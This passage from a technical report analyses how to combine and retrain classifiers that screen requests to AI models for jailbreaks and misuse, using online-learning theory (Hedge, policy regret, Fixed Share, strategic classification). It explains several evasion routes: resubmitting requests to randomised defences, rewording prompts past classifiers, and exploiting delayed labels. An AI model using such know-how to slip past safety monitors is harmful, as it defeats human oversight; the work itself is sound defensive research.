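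In the most useful result, the team added a tenth classifier trained on WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreaks new to the system, and tested on other prompts from the same dataset. When the router chose a single classifier, F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.92. The gain shrank as the system averaged more classifiers, because the others had not been trained on such prompts and their scores diluted the new one's. Hedge has a similar problem, since a specialist that is best on a rare kind of attack may never gain much weight. Separate weights for each kind of request would help, but only if the system can recognise the kind.

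BAGEL receives no labels after deployment and has no regret bound. It also selects five of its nine classifiers at random, with 126 possible combinations, so an attacker gets another chance to evade detection with each resubmission.

A more elaborate design sets new weights for every text. ARHOCD, which Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, built for social media posts, works in four steps:

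1. A language model rewrites the text several times without changing its meaning.
2. Several detectors score the original and every rewrite.
3. A neural network reads the table of scores and gives each score a weight. It starts from the assumption that detectors and rewrites with widely varying scores deserve less.
4. The weighted average decides whether the text is harmful.

During training, Chai and colleagues attacked the system and alternately updated the detectors and the weighting network on separate data. They report better detection under attack on three datasets, covering hate speech, rumours and extremist content. The method needs more computing time, since each post requires generating nine rewrites and running the three detectors a total of 30 times.

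They also prove a bound for the version with equal weights. With $M$ detectors and $N$ rewrites, the probability of a correct decision is at least

$$1 - \frac{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}{(N+1)\,M^2\,\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of detector $m$'s scores and $\delta$ is the distance between the average expected score and the threshold. Suppose a harmful post has an expected score of 0.6, the threshold is 0.5 and each score has a standard deviation of 0.2. Three detectors and nine rewrites then guarantee a correct decision with a probability of at least 87%.

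This calculation requires uncorrelated scores. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is about 0.021, which is more than $\delta^2 = 0.01$, and the bound falls below zero. There is reason to expect correlation, since the paper cites a finding that texts attackers had crafted against one classifier also fooled two others 85% and 90% of the time. The proof also assumes that the original has the same expected score as its rewrites, but an attacker chooses the original because its score is unusually low. The proof therefore gives no worst-case guarantee, though the rewriting step may still work well.

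### Competing with the best committee

Hedge is measured against the best single expert, which can be a weak baseline. Suppose three classifiers err independently on 2%, 5% and 5% of requests. The best one makes 200 errors in 10,000 requests, while a majority vote makes about 44. In *Online Mixture of Experts* (NeurIPS 2025), Liu and Etesami therefore measure regret against the best committee.

One of their algorithms estimates each expert's accuracy as labels arrive and removes experts that would lower the accuracy of a majority vote. Another keeps all the experts and recalculates their voting weights each round from optimistic estimates of their accuracy. For two-way decisions by independent experts, the best weight is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the expert's accuracy. In the example above, the weights are 3.9, 2.9 and 2.9, so the two weaker classifiers rightly outvote the best one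 when they agree.

The first algorithm's regret grows with $\log T$ and the second's with roughly $\sqrt{T}$, but both results assume that requests come from a fixed distribution, an assumption that an attacker breaks by changing methods. The tests used question-answering language models rather than guard models. On school mathematics problems, a weighted vote of nine models reached 92.7% accuracy, the most that any weights could achieve, compared with 60.4% for an older algorithm called zooming.

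Liu and Etesami assume independent experts but argue that their guarantees still hold when experts are correlated, because the algorithms use only each expert's individual accuracy. This is hard to accept for the committee that is actually best. If the two classifiers with 5% error rates always err together, they outvote the better one whenever they err, and the committee makes 500 errors even though the individual accuracies are unchanged.

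A developer can get a worst-case version of this guarantee from Hedge. Eight classifiers form 255 possible committees, and each committee's majority vote is a fixed rule that can serve as an expert. The classifiers have to run anyway, so using committees adds only arithmetic. With Freund and Schapire's tuning, Hedge makes at most 72 expected mistakes if the best committee makes 44, compared with 231 if the experts are single classifiers and the best makes 200. The guarantee doesn't require a fixed distribution or independent errors because it depends only on the mistakes each committee actually makes. Correlated errors can still prevent any committee from being much better than its best member.

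### Retraining the classifier

Retraining a classifier changes its verdicts, whereas reweighting changes only how much those verdicts count. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly retraining becomes necessary, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector with 3 billion parameters on the first month of data. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

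Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt gave the same rate. The method works when attacks change gradually, because each week's detector detects most of the new variants and can be retrained on them. The dataset suits this method because 3,000 of its jailbreaks combine only 76 templates with different harmful questions.

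Self-labelling works only under limited conditions. With one week of initial human labels instead of a month, and 1% of harmless prompts flagged, the detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 98.0% without it. The self-trained detector also caught only 9% to 14% of prompts from two kinds of automated attack absent from the data. It would have labelled the rest harmless and trained on those labels. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

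Their second tool, a monitor, could supply better labels. When the AI model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the jailbreak template from the harmful question, inserts ten other harmful questions into the template and checks how many kinds of harm result. It caught 51% and 79% of the new attacks that had obtained harmful answers. But it also flags 1% of harmless prompts, which in the running example means about 99 false alarms against at most 100 real attacks, so a reviewer should confirm its findings before they affect any weights.

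The security company Sangfor retrains a production guard model on specific threats. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how each round runs:

1. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples like them.
3. The deployed guard model judges each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the model ever gets wrong or is unsure about, and a smaller number of the easy ones.
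4. The system fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained base model on everything it has kept so far. It deploys the model if F1, here on a scale of 0 to 100, is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

The third step applies the logic of Hedge to training data, giving more influence to the examples that the model gets wrong. Removing the easy examples lowered F1 on requests for help with gambling from 98.6 to 90.1. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, failing only on an attack in a language with little training data.

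### When new weights are not enough

Ming and colleagues also tested eight guard models from other developers on six of the new threats. The table shows how much a combination could have gained by shifting weight to the best of them, and how much Sangfor gained by retraining.

| New threat | Sangfor's original model | Best of the eight others | Sangfor's model after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
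| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 27.1 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 88.8 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 84.2 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 86.6 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 78.4 | 97.0 |

The comparison favors retraining, because the team selected threats that its original model had missed and gave only the new versions training data about them. Even so, for classical Chinese, moving the weight to another guard model would have recovered most of the loss without training, as soon as enough labels arrived. For territorial misinformation, reweighting would not have been enough, because every available model was poor and zero regret against the best one would have meant an F1 of 27. A veto rule might have done better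 if the models caught different requests, but it would also have accumulated their false refusals.

A developer can tell the two situations apart by checking whether any classifier in the pool flagged the misuse that audits show the combined system missed. Automatic detection of unusual inputs cannot safely replace these audits. AdaptiveGuard, a rival system that retrains when it detects unusual prompts, never reacted to either kind of misinformation because the requests looked ordinary.

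Of all these designs, only AEGIS's plain Hedge update has a worst-case guarantee, and that guarantee covers only its labelled rounds. A developer can combine reweighting with retraining by adding each retrained model to the pool as a new expert and keeping the old version, in case the new one is worse at something.

With Freund and Schapire's setting of $\beta = 0.874$, a classifier that has made 200 mistakes has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. A new expert that started with a weight of 1 would therefore dominate the system's decisions before it had classified any requests. Starting it at the average of the current weights avoids this, because it then gains more influence only by performing well.

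## Attackers who respond to earlier decisions

Hedge's regret bound holds even against an adaptive attacker, unlike Piet and colleagues' results on weekly retraining. But regret compares the system with the experts on the requests actually sent, and the attacker might have sent different ones if the system had followed another expert, so a system can have zero regret and still make thousands of avoidable mistakes.

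### Why the regret bound still holds

Hedge's weights depend on past verdicts and labels but not on which experts it drew. The error probabilities $q_t$ are therefore the same in every run on a given sequence of labelled requests, and their sum satisfies the bound. An adaptive attacker may produce a different sequence in each run, but the bound holds for every sequence. Earlier draws don't help the attacker predict the next one, because the system makes each draw independently.

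In *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces*, Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026) let the opponent see the learner's probabilities but not the current draw, as Freund and Schapire do. Filmus and colleagues treat adaptive and oblivious opponents as equivalent if the learner always receives the correct label, since that label doesn't depend on the draw. This argument fails with partial labels. If reviewers see only blocked requests, earlier draws determine which labels the learner receives and therefore affect its weights.

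Drawing new noise each round matters because attackers adapt. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) analyses an algorithm that randomises by adding noise. Against an oblivious opponent, reusing the same noise gives the same expected regret as drawing new noise each round, but the proof for adaptive opponents requires new noise.

### Zero regret and 5,000 misses

Suppose a system has two new classifiers, A and B, and each round it picks one at random, in proportion to their weights, and follows its decision. Whenever B decides, the system also runs an account check that bans any account the attacker holds. After a round decided by A, the attacker sends a harmful request that both classifiers miss. After a round decided by B, the attacker has no working account, so the next request is harmless and both classifiers pass it.

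The two classifiers are right or wrong together in every round, so their weights stay equal and each decides about half of the requests. Over 10,000 requests, about 5,000 follow a round decided by A, and the system misses all of them. Each classifier, scored on the same 10,000 requests, misses the same ones, so the regret is exactly zero. If the system had used B throughout, it would have missed at most the first request.

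*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the classical model as stateless, meaning that an action affects only the current round. That assumption fails here. Better tuning of $\beta$ would not help, because the labels show no difference between A and B. The difference appears only in later rounds, and a developer can measure it by comparing how much misuse follows each classifier's decisions. The comparison is fair because the system chose the classifier at random.

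Running the account check on every request, whichever classifier the system draws, is also a simple fix in this case. But bans limit what the system can learn. Using a model of money-laundering detection, Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026) point out in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* that freezing a suspicious transaction prevents a loss now but removes data that could improve later detection.

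Regret can also make a good classifier look bad. Suppose a strict classifier deters all attackers while it is in use, but wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests. Over 10,000 requests, all harmless, it makes 100 false refusals. A rule that never blocks would have made no mistakes on those requests, so the strict classifier has a regret of 100. In a Hedge pool with $\beta = 0.874$, those 100 errors would leave it with about a millionth of the weight of the never-block rule. The system would then stop blocking, and the attackers would have a reason to return.

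*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn an average of 0.6 per round, while two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2. Yet tit-for-tat's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because defecting would have earned more against each move the opponent actually made.

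### Policy regret

Policy regret compares the learner with an expert that had been in charge from the start, including the attacker's response to it. Let $X_t$ be the expert that the learner follows in round $t$, and let the loss $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$ depend on all its choices so far. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret as

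$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Ordinary regret uses $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$ in the second sum, so it changes only the current choice, not the history. As Arora and colleagues put it, this describes an attacker who reacts to the learner's real choices while the learner secretly makes others. Ordinary regret and policy regret are equal against an oblivious opponent. In the example above, ordinary regret is zero and policy regret is about 5,000.

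Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. The opponent in their proof reacts only to the learner's first choice. Let $y$ be an expert that the learner follows in round one with probability $p$. If the learner follows $y$ in that round, every later round has a loss of 1 whatever the learner does. Otherwise, every round has a loss of 0. The learner's expected loss over $T$ rounds is $p(T-1)$, while following any other expert from the start would have given a loss of 0. With eight equally weighted classifiers and 10,000 requests, the expected loss is about 1,250 mistakes, and ordinary regret is again zero.

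Real attackers are rarely so extreme, but an early success could attract many others who never leave. Changing the weights later cannot undo that, so a guarantee on policy regret must assume that old decisions eventually stop affecting the attacker's behavior.

### Attackers with limited memory

An opponent has a memory of $m$ if the loss in each round depends only on the learner's current choice and the $m$ choices before it. The attacker who faces A and B has a memory of 1. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the opponent to always respond the same way to the same recent behaviour. Such an opponent's response to a fixed policy settles after $m$ repetitions, so a developer could learn a classifier's long-run effect by running it for long enough. Attackers who keep inventing new jailbreaks don't meet this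 definition.

Arora and colleagues use the same idea to convert an ordinary learning algorithm into one with low policy regret. The learner divides the requests into blocks of length $\tau$, follows one expert for a whole block, and then updates once, using the average loss in that block. In the first $m$ rounds of a block, the attacker may still be reacting to the previous expert. After that, the losses are the ones the current expert would have suffered if it had been in use all along. If the original algorithm has regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, policy regret is at most

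$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer blocks reduce how much the transitions add to the bound, but leave fewer updates to learn from. With the best block length, the bound grows as $T^{2/3}$ if $R$ grows as $\sqrt{J}$.

The underlying algorithm should learn only from the expert it followed, because when it follows classifier A, the labels show how classifier B would have judged the requests that A provoked, but not which requests B would have provoked. EXP3, a standard algorithm for this kind of feedback, has a regret bound of $\sqrt{7JN\ln N}$ over $J$ blocks with $N$ classifiers. For two classifiers, 10,000 requests and an attacker with a memory of 1, the best blocks are about 16 requests long and the overall bound is about 1,890 mistakes. With eight classifiers, the bound rises to about 4,290. With two classifiers and a memory of 100, it is about 9,000,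 which is almost no guarantee.

These are worst cases. One block each of A and B would show a clear difference, since nearly every request in A's block would be a miss, compared with at most one in B's.

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) compares how fast the unavoidable policy regret grows against different opponents. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors. For $T = 10{,}000$ requests, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 and $T^{2/3}$ is about 464.

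| Opponent | Learner sees every expert's loss | Learner sees only the loss of the expert it followed |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Oblivious, with a charge for each change of expert | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Fixed memory of 2 or more | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Unlimited memory | $T$ | $T$ |

Full labels therefore don't restore the usual $\sqrt{T}$ rate against an opponent with a memory of 2. In the proof, the opponent gives both experts the same loss in every round, based on the learner's last two choices, so the learner finds out no more from seeing both losses than from seeing one. The experts' underlying losses drift up and down together, with one about $T^{-1/3}$ below the other, and each change of expert adds 1 to the learner's loss. The learner can find out which expert is better only by changing experts, which takes on the order of $T^{2/3}$ changes.

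The proven minimum is $(T-1)^{2/3}/40$, or about 12 mistakes in 10,000 requests, so the result matters more for its growth rate than for its size. The proof also lets losses drift outside any fixed range, but losses that count mistakes are bounded. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) removes this assumption for learners that see only the loss of the expert they followed. That result should also hold for learners that see full labels, because the opponent's trick makes the two kinds of feedback equivalent.

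Liu and colleagues argue that bounded memory can be too strong an assumption. If a player acts differently in the first round, the other may respond differently, and each changed response can alter the next, well beyond $m$ rounds. A ban could have this lasting effect if it pushed an attacker towards a new technique. Liu and colleagues propose a measure that also lets the comparison strategy respond to history and change over time, but it still requires limits on how strongly the players react to the past. Their experiments use games such as Stag Hunt, so they provide no evidence about misuse classifiers.

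Low policy regret can also be a weak guarantee, because it compares the system with a single expert that the attacker has had time to study. If an attacker can learn to beat each classifier when it runs alone, every expert in the comparison does badly, and a system can match the best of them and still perform poorly. Adding committees and a veto rule to the pool raises the standard, provided they are harder to beat than the individual classifiers.

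### Submitting the same request again

Randomising the decision protects the total number of mistakes, but it helps an attacker who needs only one success. If each draw passes a harmful request with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of 22 tries succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 90\%.$$

An attacker can benefit from resubmitting the same input to a randomised defence, which Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They tested it on randomised smoothing, a defence for image classifiers that adds random noise to copies of an image, labels each copy and takes a majority vote. Accuracy fell as the attacker resubmitted the same image when each attempt used new noise, but not when every attempt used the same noise.

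A mistake bound cannot reveal this problem. Suppose attackers submit 100 different harmful requests 22 times each, and each random draw has a 10% chance of letting a request through. If the system makes a fresh draw for every submission, it averages 220 misses, and about 90 of the 100 requests get through at least once. If it instead draws once per request and repeats that decision, it still averages 220 misses, but only about 10 requests get through, each 22 times. For dangerous instructions, the number of different requests that get through is usually what matters.

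Fast labeling limits the damage, because the label on each failed attempt shows which experts would have passed the request. If each label arrives before the next try and $\beta = 0.874$, those experts lose weight quickly, and the attacker's chance of succeeding within 22 tries falls from 90% to about 56%. Unlimited tries would raise it only to about 58%. If review takes hours or days, an attacker can finish all 22 tries before the first label arrives.

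A system can also fix the draw for each request by computing the random number from the prompt's text with a secret key. Or it can fix the draw for each account by drawing an expert when the account opens and continuing to use that expert. The table gives the chance of at least one success in 22 tries, assuming that the weights don't change and that experts holding 10% of the weight pass every version of the request.

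| How the system decides | Same text, one account | Slightly different texts, one account | Same text, 22 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Draw fixed by text | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Draw fixed by account | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Deterministic weighted vote | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fixing the draw by text is easy to defeat, since adding a space may produce a new draw. Ignoring spacing and punctuation helps a little, but doesn't stop an attacker from rewording the text. Fixing the draw by account forces the attacker to obtain another account for each new draw, which is a real obstacle if opening one requires payment or proof of identity. However, an attacker whose account is assigned a lenient expert can keep exploiting it, and an ordinary user assigned a strict one may be wrongly refused repeatedly.

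Both schemes also reuse draws, so they lose the regret guarantee against adaptive attackers. An attacker who finds a text that passes can send it repeatedly. One compromise is to remember only refusals, so that the system refuses any repeat of a refused request but draws again for every other request. It should keep a separate memory for each account, because otherwise one unlucky draw could block a common harmless question for everyone.

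The deterministic vote does best in the table because the experts that pass the request hold a minority of the weight. If they held most of it, the vote would pass the request every time. The rule that uses the verdicts, described earlier for $\beta = 1/2$, also blocks this request with certainty, because experts with at least seven-eighths of the weight block it. It doesn't give the same protection when the weight is more evenly divided. If experts holding 20% of the weight pass a request, the rule must let it through at least 11% of the time, and an attacker who tries 22 times has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once.

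Lucas and colleagues advise against randomness where possible. They compared random and deterministic versions of three image defences under optimised attacks, and concluded that randomness was not what made the defences robust. However, a diffusion-based defence kept 88% accuracy with random noise but only 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised its accuracy to 83%. Yang (2018) had earlier reported, in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, that randomising both the training and the use of a model improved its resistance to evasion in intrusion detection and spam filtering.

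*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends testing a randomised defence with its randomness switched off first, to check that the attack works. Testers should then turn the randomness back on and report the attack's success rate after one attempt and after many.

### When attackers change their methods

Attackers also respond by moving to new kinds of jailbreak, and the best expert can change when they do. Littlestone and Warmuth's lower limit on the weights is one remedy. Another is Fixed Share, from Herbster and Warmuth's *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998). *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) describes that paper as the first study of a best expert that changes over time.

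Fixed Share adds one step to Hedge. After cutting the weights for errors, the system takes a fraction $\alpha$ of every expert's weight and divides the total equally among all $N$ experts. If $v_i$ is expert $i$'s weight after the cut, its new weight is

$$w_i = (1-\alpha)v_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is Hedge. If $\alpha$ is positive, every expert keeps at least $\alpha/N$ of the total weight, so an expert that did badly against old attacks can recover when new ones appear.

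The regret bound compares the learner with the best sequence of experts that changes at most $s$ times. Fixed Share makes the same decisions as Hedge would if every possible sequence of experts were an expert in its own right, with less starting weight on sequences that change often. The $\ln N$ in Hedge's bound then becomes

$$L = (s+1)\ln N + (T-1)\,H\!\left(\frac{s}{T-1}\right),$$

where $H(\alpha) = -\alpha\ln\alpha - (1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$. The first term covers the choice of an expert for each period, and the second covers the timing of the changes. The matching setting is $\alpha = s/(T-1)$, which *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011) also uses in a version where new experts join over time, as retrained guard models would.

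With no changes, the rounds-only bound $\sqrt{TL/2}$ is about 102, the same regret as in the running example. Five changes raise $L$ from about 2.1 to 55.5 and the bound to about 527, mostly because the timing of the changes is unknown. The recommended settings are $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $\beta = 0.81$. An expert at the minimum share would overtake a dominant one after making about 46 fewer errors, compared with 380 in the earlier example of the guard model and the probe.

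The larger bound is worth accepting only if changing experts avoids many mistakes. Hedge's loss-based formula guarantees at most 231 expected mistakes when the best single classifier makes 200. Fixed Share's guarantee is better only if the best sequence with five changes makes about 80 mistakes or fewer. A developer can check this by dividing old labelled requests into six periods and adding up the mistakes made by the best classifier for each period.

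Herbster and Warmuth's original regret bound, which grows only as $s\log(T/s)$, looks much stronger, but it applies to "mixable" losses, as *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) notes. These include the logarithmic loss on probability forecasts, but not the 0-or-1 loss on a decision to block or answer.

An adaptive attacker can also make the best expert change often. With 50 changes, about one every 200 requests, the regret bound is about 1,450. A developer who cannot predict the number of changes can instead use a bound cited in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019), which covers every stretch of requests up to a chosen length. For eight experts and stretches of 1,000 requests, it allows about 268 extra mistakes per stretch, which is too loose to be reassuring on its own.

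Fixed Share doesn't solve the problem of policy regret, since it still scores every expert on the requests that the attacker actually sent. In the example with classifiers A and B, the weights would stay equal and the system would still miss about 5,000 requests.

### Several categories of harm

Some systems must also identify the kind of harm a request involves, such as chemical weapons, fraud or malware. If reviewers record the correct category, adaptive and oblivious opponents remain equivalent. If reviewers only mark the system's answer right or wrong, an adaptive opponent can do more damage, because marking an answer wrong rules out only one category.

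Filmus and colleagues compare oblivious and adaptive opponents when there are $K$ categories. In their example, there are $K$ experts, each of which always names a different category, and the best one contradicts the reviewers' feedback at most $k$ times. An oblivious opponent can force on the order of $K + k$ mistakes, while an adaptive one can force at least $(K-1)k/2$. When $k$ equals $K$, adaptivity therefore multiplies the mistakes by a factor of order $K$. In the proof, the adaptive opponent picks the correct category at random each round and uses the learner's guesses only to decide when to stop, which it does once the learner has guessed right $k/2$ times or after $Kk/2$ rounds.

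For ten categories ($K = 10$) and $k = 200$, the adaptive opponent can force at least 900 mistakes. The upper bound against an oblivious opponent is $34(K+k)$, or 7,140, so the proofs don't show that the adaptive opponent can force more mistakes at this size. With $k = 200$, they show this only for more than about 100 categories.

Part of the gap also comes from how errors are counted in the theorem. Suppose the system labels a fraud request as chemical, and the reviewer marks the answer wrong. An expert that said "malware" was also wrong, but the feedback only rules out "chemical", so this error doesn't count towards the expert's $k$. Against an adaptive opponent, the best expert may therefore make many more than $k$ real mistakes.

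This disadvantage disappears when there are only two labels, such as misuse and harmless, because learning that one is wrong reveals that the other is right. A developer with more categories can avoid it by asking reviewers to record the correct category whenever they mark an answer wrong.

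## Requests reworded to get past the classifiers

Rewording a harmful request may get it past some or all of the classifiers. If at least one still flags the request, Hedge can adapt by shifting weight toward the classifiers that catch it, but no choice of weights can help if they all miss it.

Suppose attackers add 1,000 harmful requests to the running example, worded so that seven of the eight classifiers let them through. With equal starting weights, $\beta = 0.874$ and a label after every request, Hedge soon moves most of its weight to the eighth classifier and misses about 16 of the 1,000 on average. If the eighth classifier had already made 50 more mistakes than each of the others, Hedge would miss about 65.

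If the wording fools all eight classifiers, the system answers all 1,000 requests, and the labels leave the classifiers' relative weights unchanged. The best classifier's total rises from 200 mistakes to 1,200, and Hedge's bound rises from 231 to 1,231. Regret is still at most 31, so the guarantee holds even though the system stopped none of the new requests. The developer has to retrain a classifier or add a new one, as with any miss that all the classifiers share.

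Attackers need only a wording that the system's current rule lets through, even if some of the classifiers would flag it. If the rule changes, they can look for another wording.

### People who respond to the classifier

*Strategic classification* is the study of people who change what a classifier sees to get the decision they want. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) gives the example of loan applicants who hold several credit cards to raise their credit scores, which doesn't make them more likely to repay. In misuse detection, people want an answer, so the theory's "positive" label corresponds to letting a request through.

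A *manipulation graph* describes the changes people can make. Each point in the graph is a possible wording, and a line joins two wordings if a person who starts with one can use the other instead. The graph's maximum degree, $\Delta$, is the largest number of alternatives that any wording has. Each round runs as follows:

1. The learner announces a rule that allows some wordings and blocks the rest.
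2. A person arrives with an original wording $u$. If the rule blocks $u$ but allows one of its alternatives, the person submits that alternative. Otherwise the person submits $u$.
3. The learner sees only the submitted wording, and then the correct label.

Write $N[u]$ for the set containing $u$ and its alternatives. The loss of a rule $h$ is

$$\ell(h,u)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the request is harmful and } h \text{ allows some wording in } N[u],\\ 1 & \text{if the request is harmless and } h \text{ blocks every wording in } N[u],\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

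Harmless users can reword too, so a false refusal occurs only when the rule blocks every wording they could use.

Regret in this model compares the learner's loss with the loss the best expert would have had if people had responded to that expert. This makes it close to policy regret, and a much harder test for experts than recorded traffic. If each of 1,000 alternative versions of a harmful request independently had a 0.1% chance of getting past a classifier, at least one would succeed for about 63% of harmful requests. A classifier that makes 200 mistakes on recorded requests could therefore make far more when these alternatives are counted.

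### Why a majority vote fails

If one of the $N$ experts is perfect and nobody rewords their requests, the halving algorithm makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues show that it can make a mistake in every round when people reword their requests.

Their example has one central wording with $\Delta$ alternatives. People can switch between the centre and any alternative, but not directly between two alternatives. Each of the $\Delta$ experts allows a different alternative and blocks everything else.

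Suppose a harmless person arrives with the central wording. If the system used any one expert alone, this person would switch to the alternative that expert allows and get an answer. A majority vote blocks every alternative, because only one expert allows each, so the system refuses the request. No expert was wrong, so the algorithm has no expert to drop, and the system refuses the request again whenever it returns.

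Counting how each expert would vote after the person rewords the request doesn't solve the problem. Someone who starts at the central wording would eventually get an answer under every expert, so this vote allows the central wording and blocks the alternatives. A person whose harmful request starts as alternative 3 can then switch to the central wording and get an answer. Only expert 3 would have made this mistake, but the learner receives only the central wording, which doesn't identify the expert to drop.

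The same graph gives a lower bound for every deterministic learner. An opponent who knows the learner's rule chooses the next person accordingly:

| Learner's rule | Next person | Learner's mistake | Experts that would err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows the centre | Harmful request, starting at any alternative $j$ | Miss | Only expert $j$ |
| Blocks the centre, allows alternative $j$ | Harmful request, starting at $j$ | Miss | Only expert $j$ |
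| Blocks everything | Harmless request, starting at the centre | False refusal | None |

In each round, the learner errs and at most one expert does. After $\Delta - 1$ rounds, at least one of the $\Delta$ experts has made no mistakes, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than $\Delta - 1$ mistakes even if one expert is perfect. If the opponent continues, the learner makes at least $\Delta$ times as many mistakes as the best expert.

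### A vote that leans towards answering

The majority vote fails because it blocks wordings that only a few experts allow, and then learns nothing from the refusal. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore lower the number of votes needed to allow a wording. Their biased vote allows it if at least a fraction $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the remaining experts do. After a mistake, it drops experts as follows:

- **After a miss,** it drops every expert that allows the submitted wording. Each of them would have let the same person through, and together they make up at least $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the pool.
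- **After a false refusal,** it drops every expert that blocks the submitted wording and all its alternatives. The person found nothing to switch to, so fewer than $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the experts allow any one of these wordings. There are at most $\Delta+1$ of them, which leaves at least $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the experts blocking them all.

Every mistake thus removes at least $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the pool but never a perfect expert, and the number of mistakes is at most

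$$(\Delta+2)\ln N.$$

If no expert is perfect, a weighted version of the vote keeps the experts that would otherwise be dropped and multiplies their weights by $1/e$. When the best expert makes $k$ mistakes, the weighted vote makes at most $e(\Delta+2)(\ln N + k)$ mistakes.

### The cost of 1,000 rewordings

For eight classifiers, one of them perfect, and up to 1,000 usable rewordings per request, the first formula gives $1{,}002 \times \ln 8$, or about 2,084 mistakes. If nobody reworded requests, the halving algorithm would make at most 3 mistakes.

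The figure of 2,084 greatly overstates the danger for such a small pool. Every mistake removes at least one classifier, so the biased vote makes at most seven mistakes. The formula gives a better guarantee than this count only if the pool has more than about 9,100 experts. The lower bound of $\Delta - 1$ requires as many experts as rewordings. An opponent facing eight classifiers can therefore use only eight of the 1,000 rewordings, which forces seven mistakes.

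The biased vote also has a drawback for misuse detection. With a threshold of 1 in 1,002, one of the eight classifiers is enough to let a request through, which is the opposite of a veto rule. An attacker therefore has to fool only the weakest classifier still in the pool.

When the best classifier makes 200 mistakes, the weighted formula gives a bound of about 550,000, although there are only 10,000 requests. The published proof underestimates how much weight the update removes per mistake. Correcting this reduces the factor $e$ to about 1.6, but the bound is still about 320,000.

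A much simpler method works better for a small pool. The system follows one classifier until it has made 201 mistakes, then moves to the next. While the system follows a classifier, people respond to that classifier, so the system's mistakes are exactly the ones it would make alone. The best classifier never reaches 201, so the total is at most

$$7 \times 201 + 200 = 1{,}607.$$

Using a centre and eight alternatives, the opponent can make any deterministic learner err 1,607 times in a row. At most one of the eight experts errs in each round, so the best one makes at most 200 mistakes. Rewording therefore raises the number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can be forced to make from twice the best expert's total to about eight times that total, a factor that matches the number of classifiers.

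The simple method needs an estimate of $k$ but no manipulation graph. The biased vote needs a graph, although Ahmadi and colleagues prove that including rewordings people can't use only raises $\Delta$ in the bound. Omitting rewordings they can use is more serious, and nobody can list every way to rephrase a prompt in ordinary language.

### Publishing or hiding the random draw

A randomised learner can draw its rule before or after people choose their wording, and Ahmadi and colleagues find that the order matters a great deal.

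If people know only the probabilities, they choose the wording most likely to get through. A slightly modified version of the opponent from the deterministic proof sends a harmful request that can use some wording with at least an even chance of getting through. If no wording has that chance, the opponent sends a harmless request that starts at the centre. Either way, the learner errs with probability at least one half. Over 10,000 requests with eight experts, it makes at least 5,000 expected mistakes, while the best expert makes at most 1,250. The regret grows in proportion to the number of requests.

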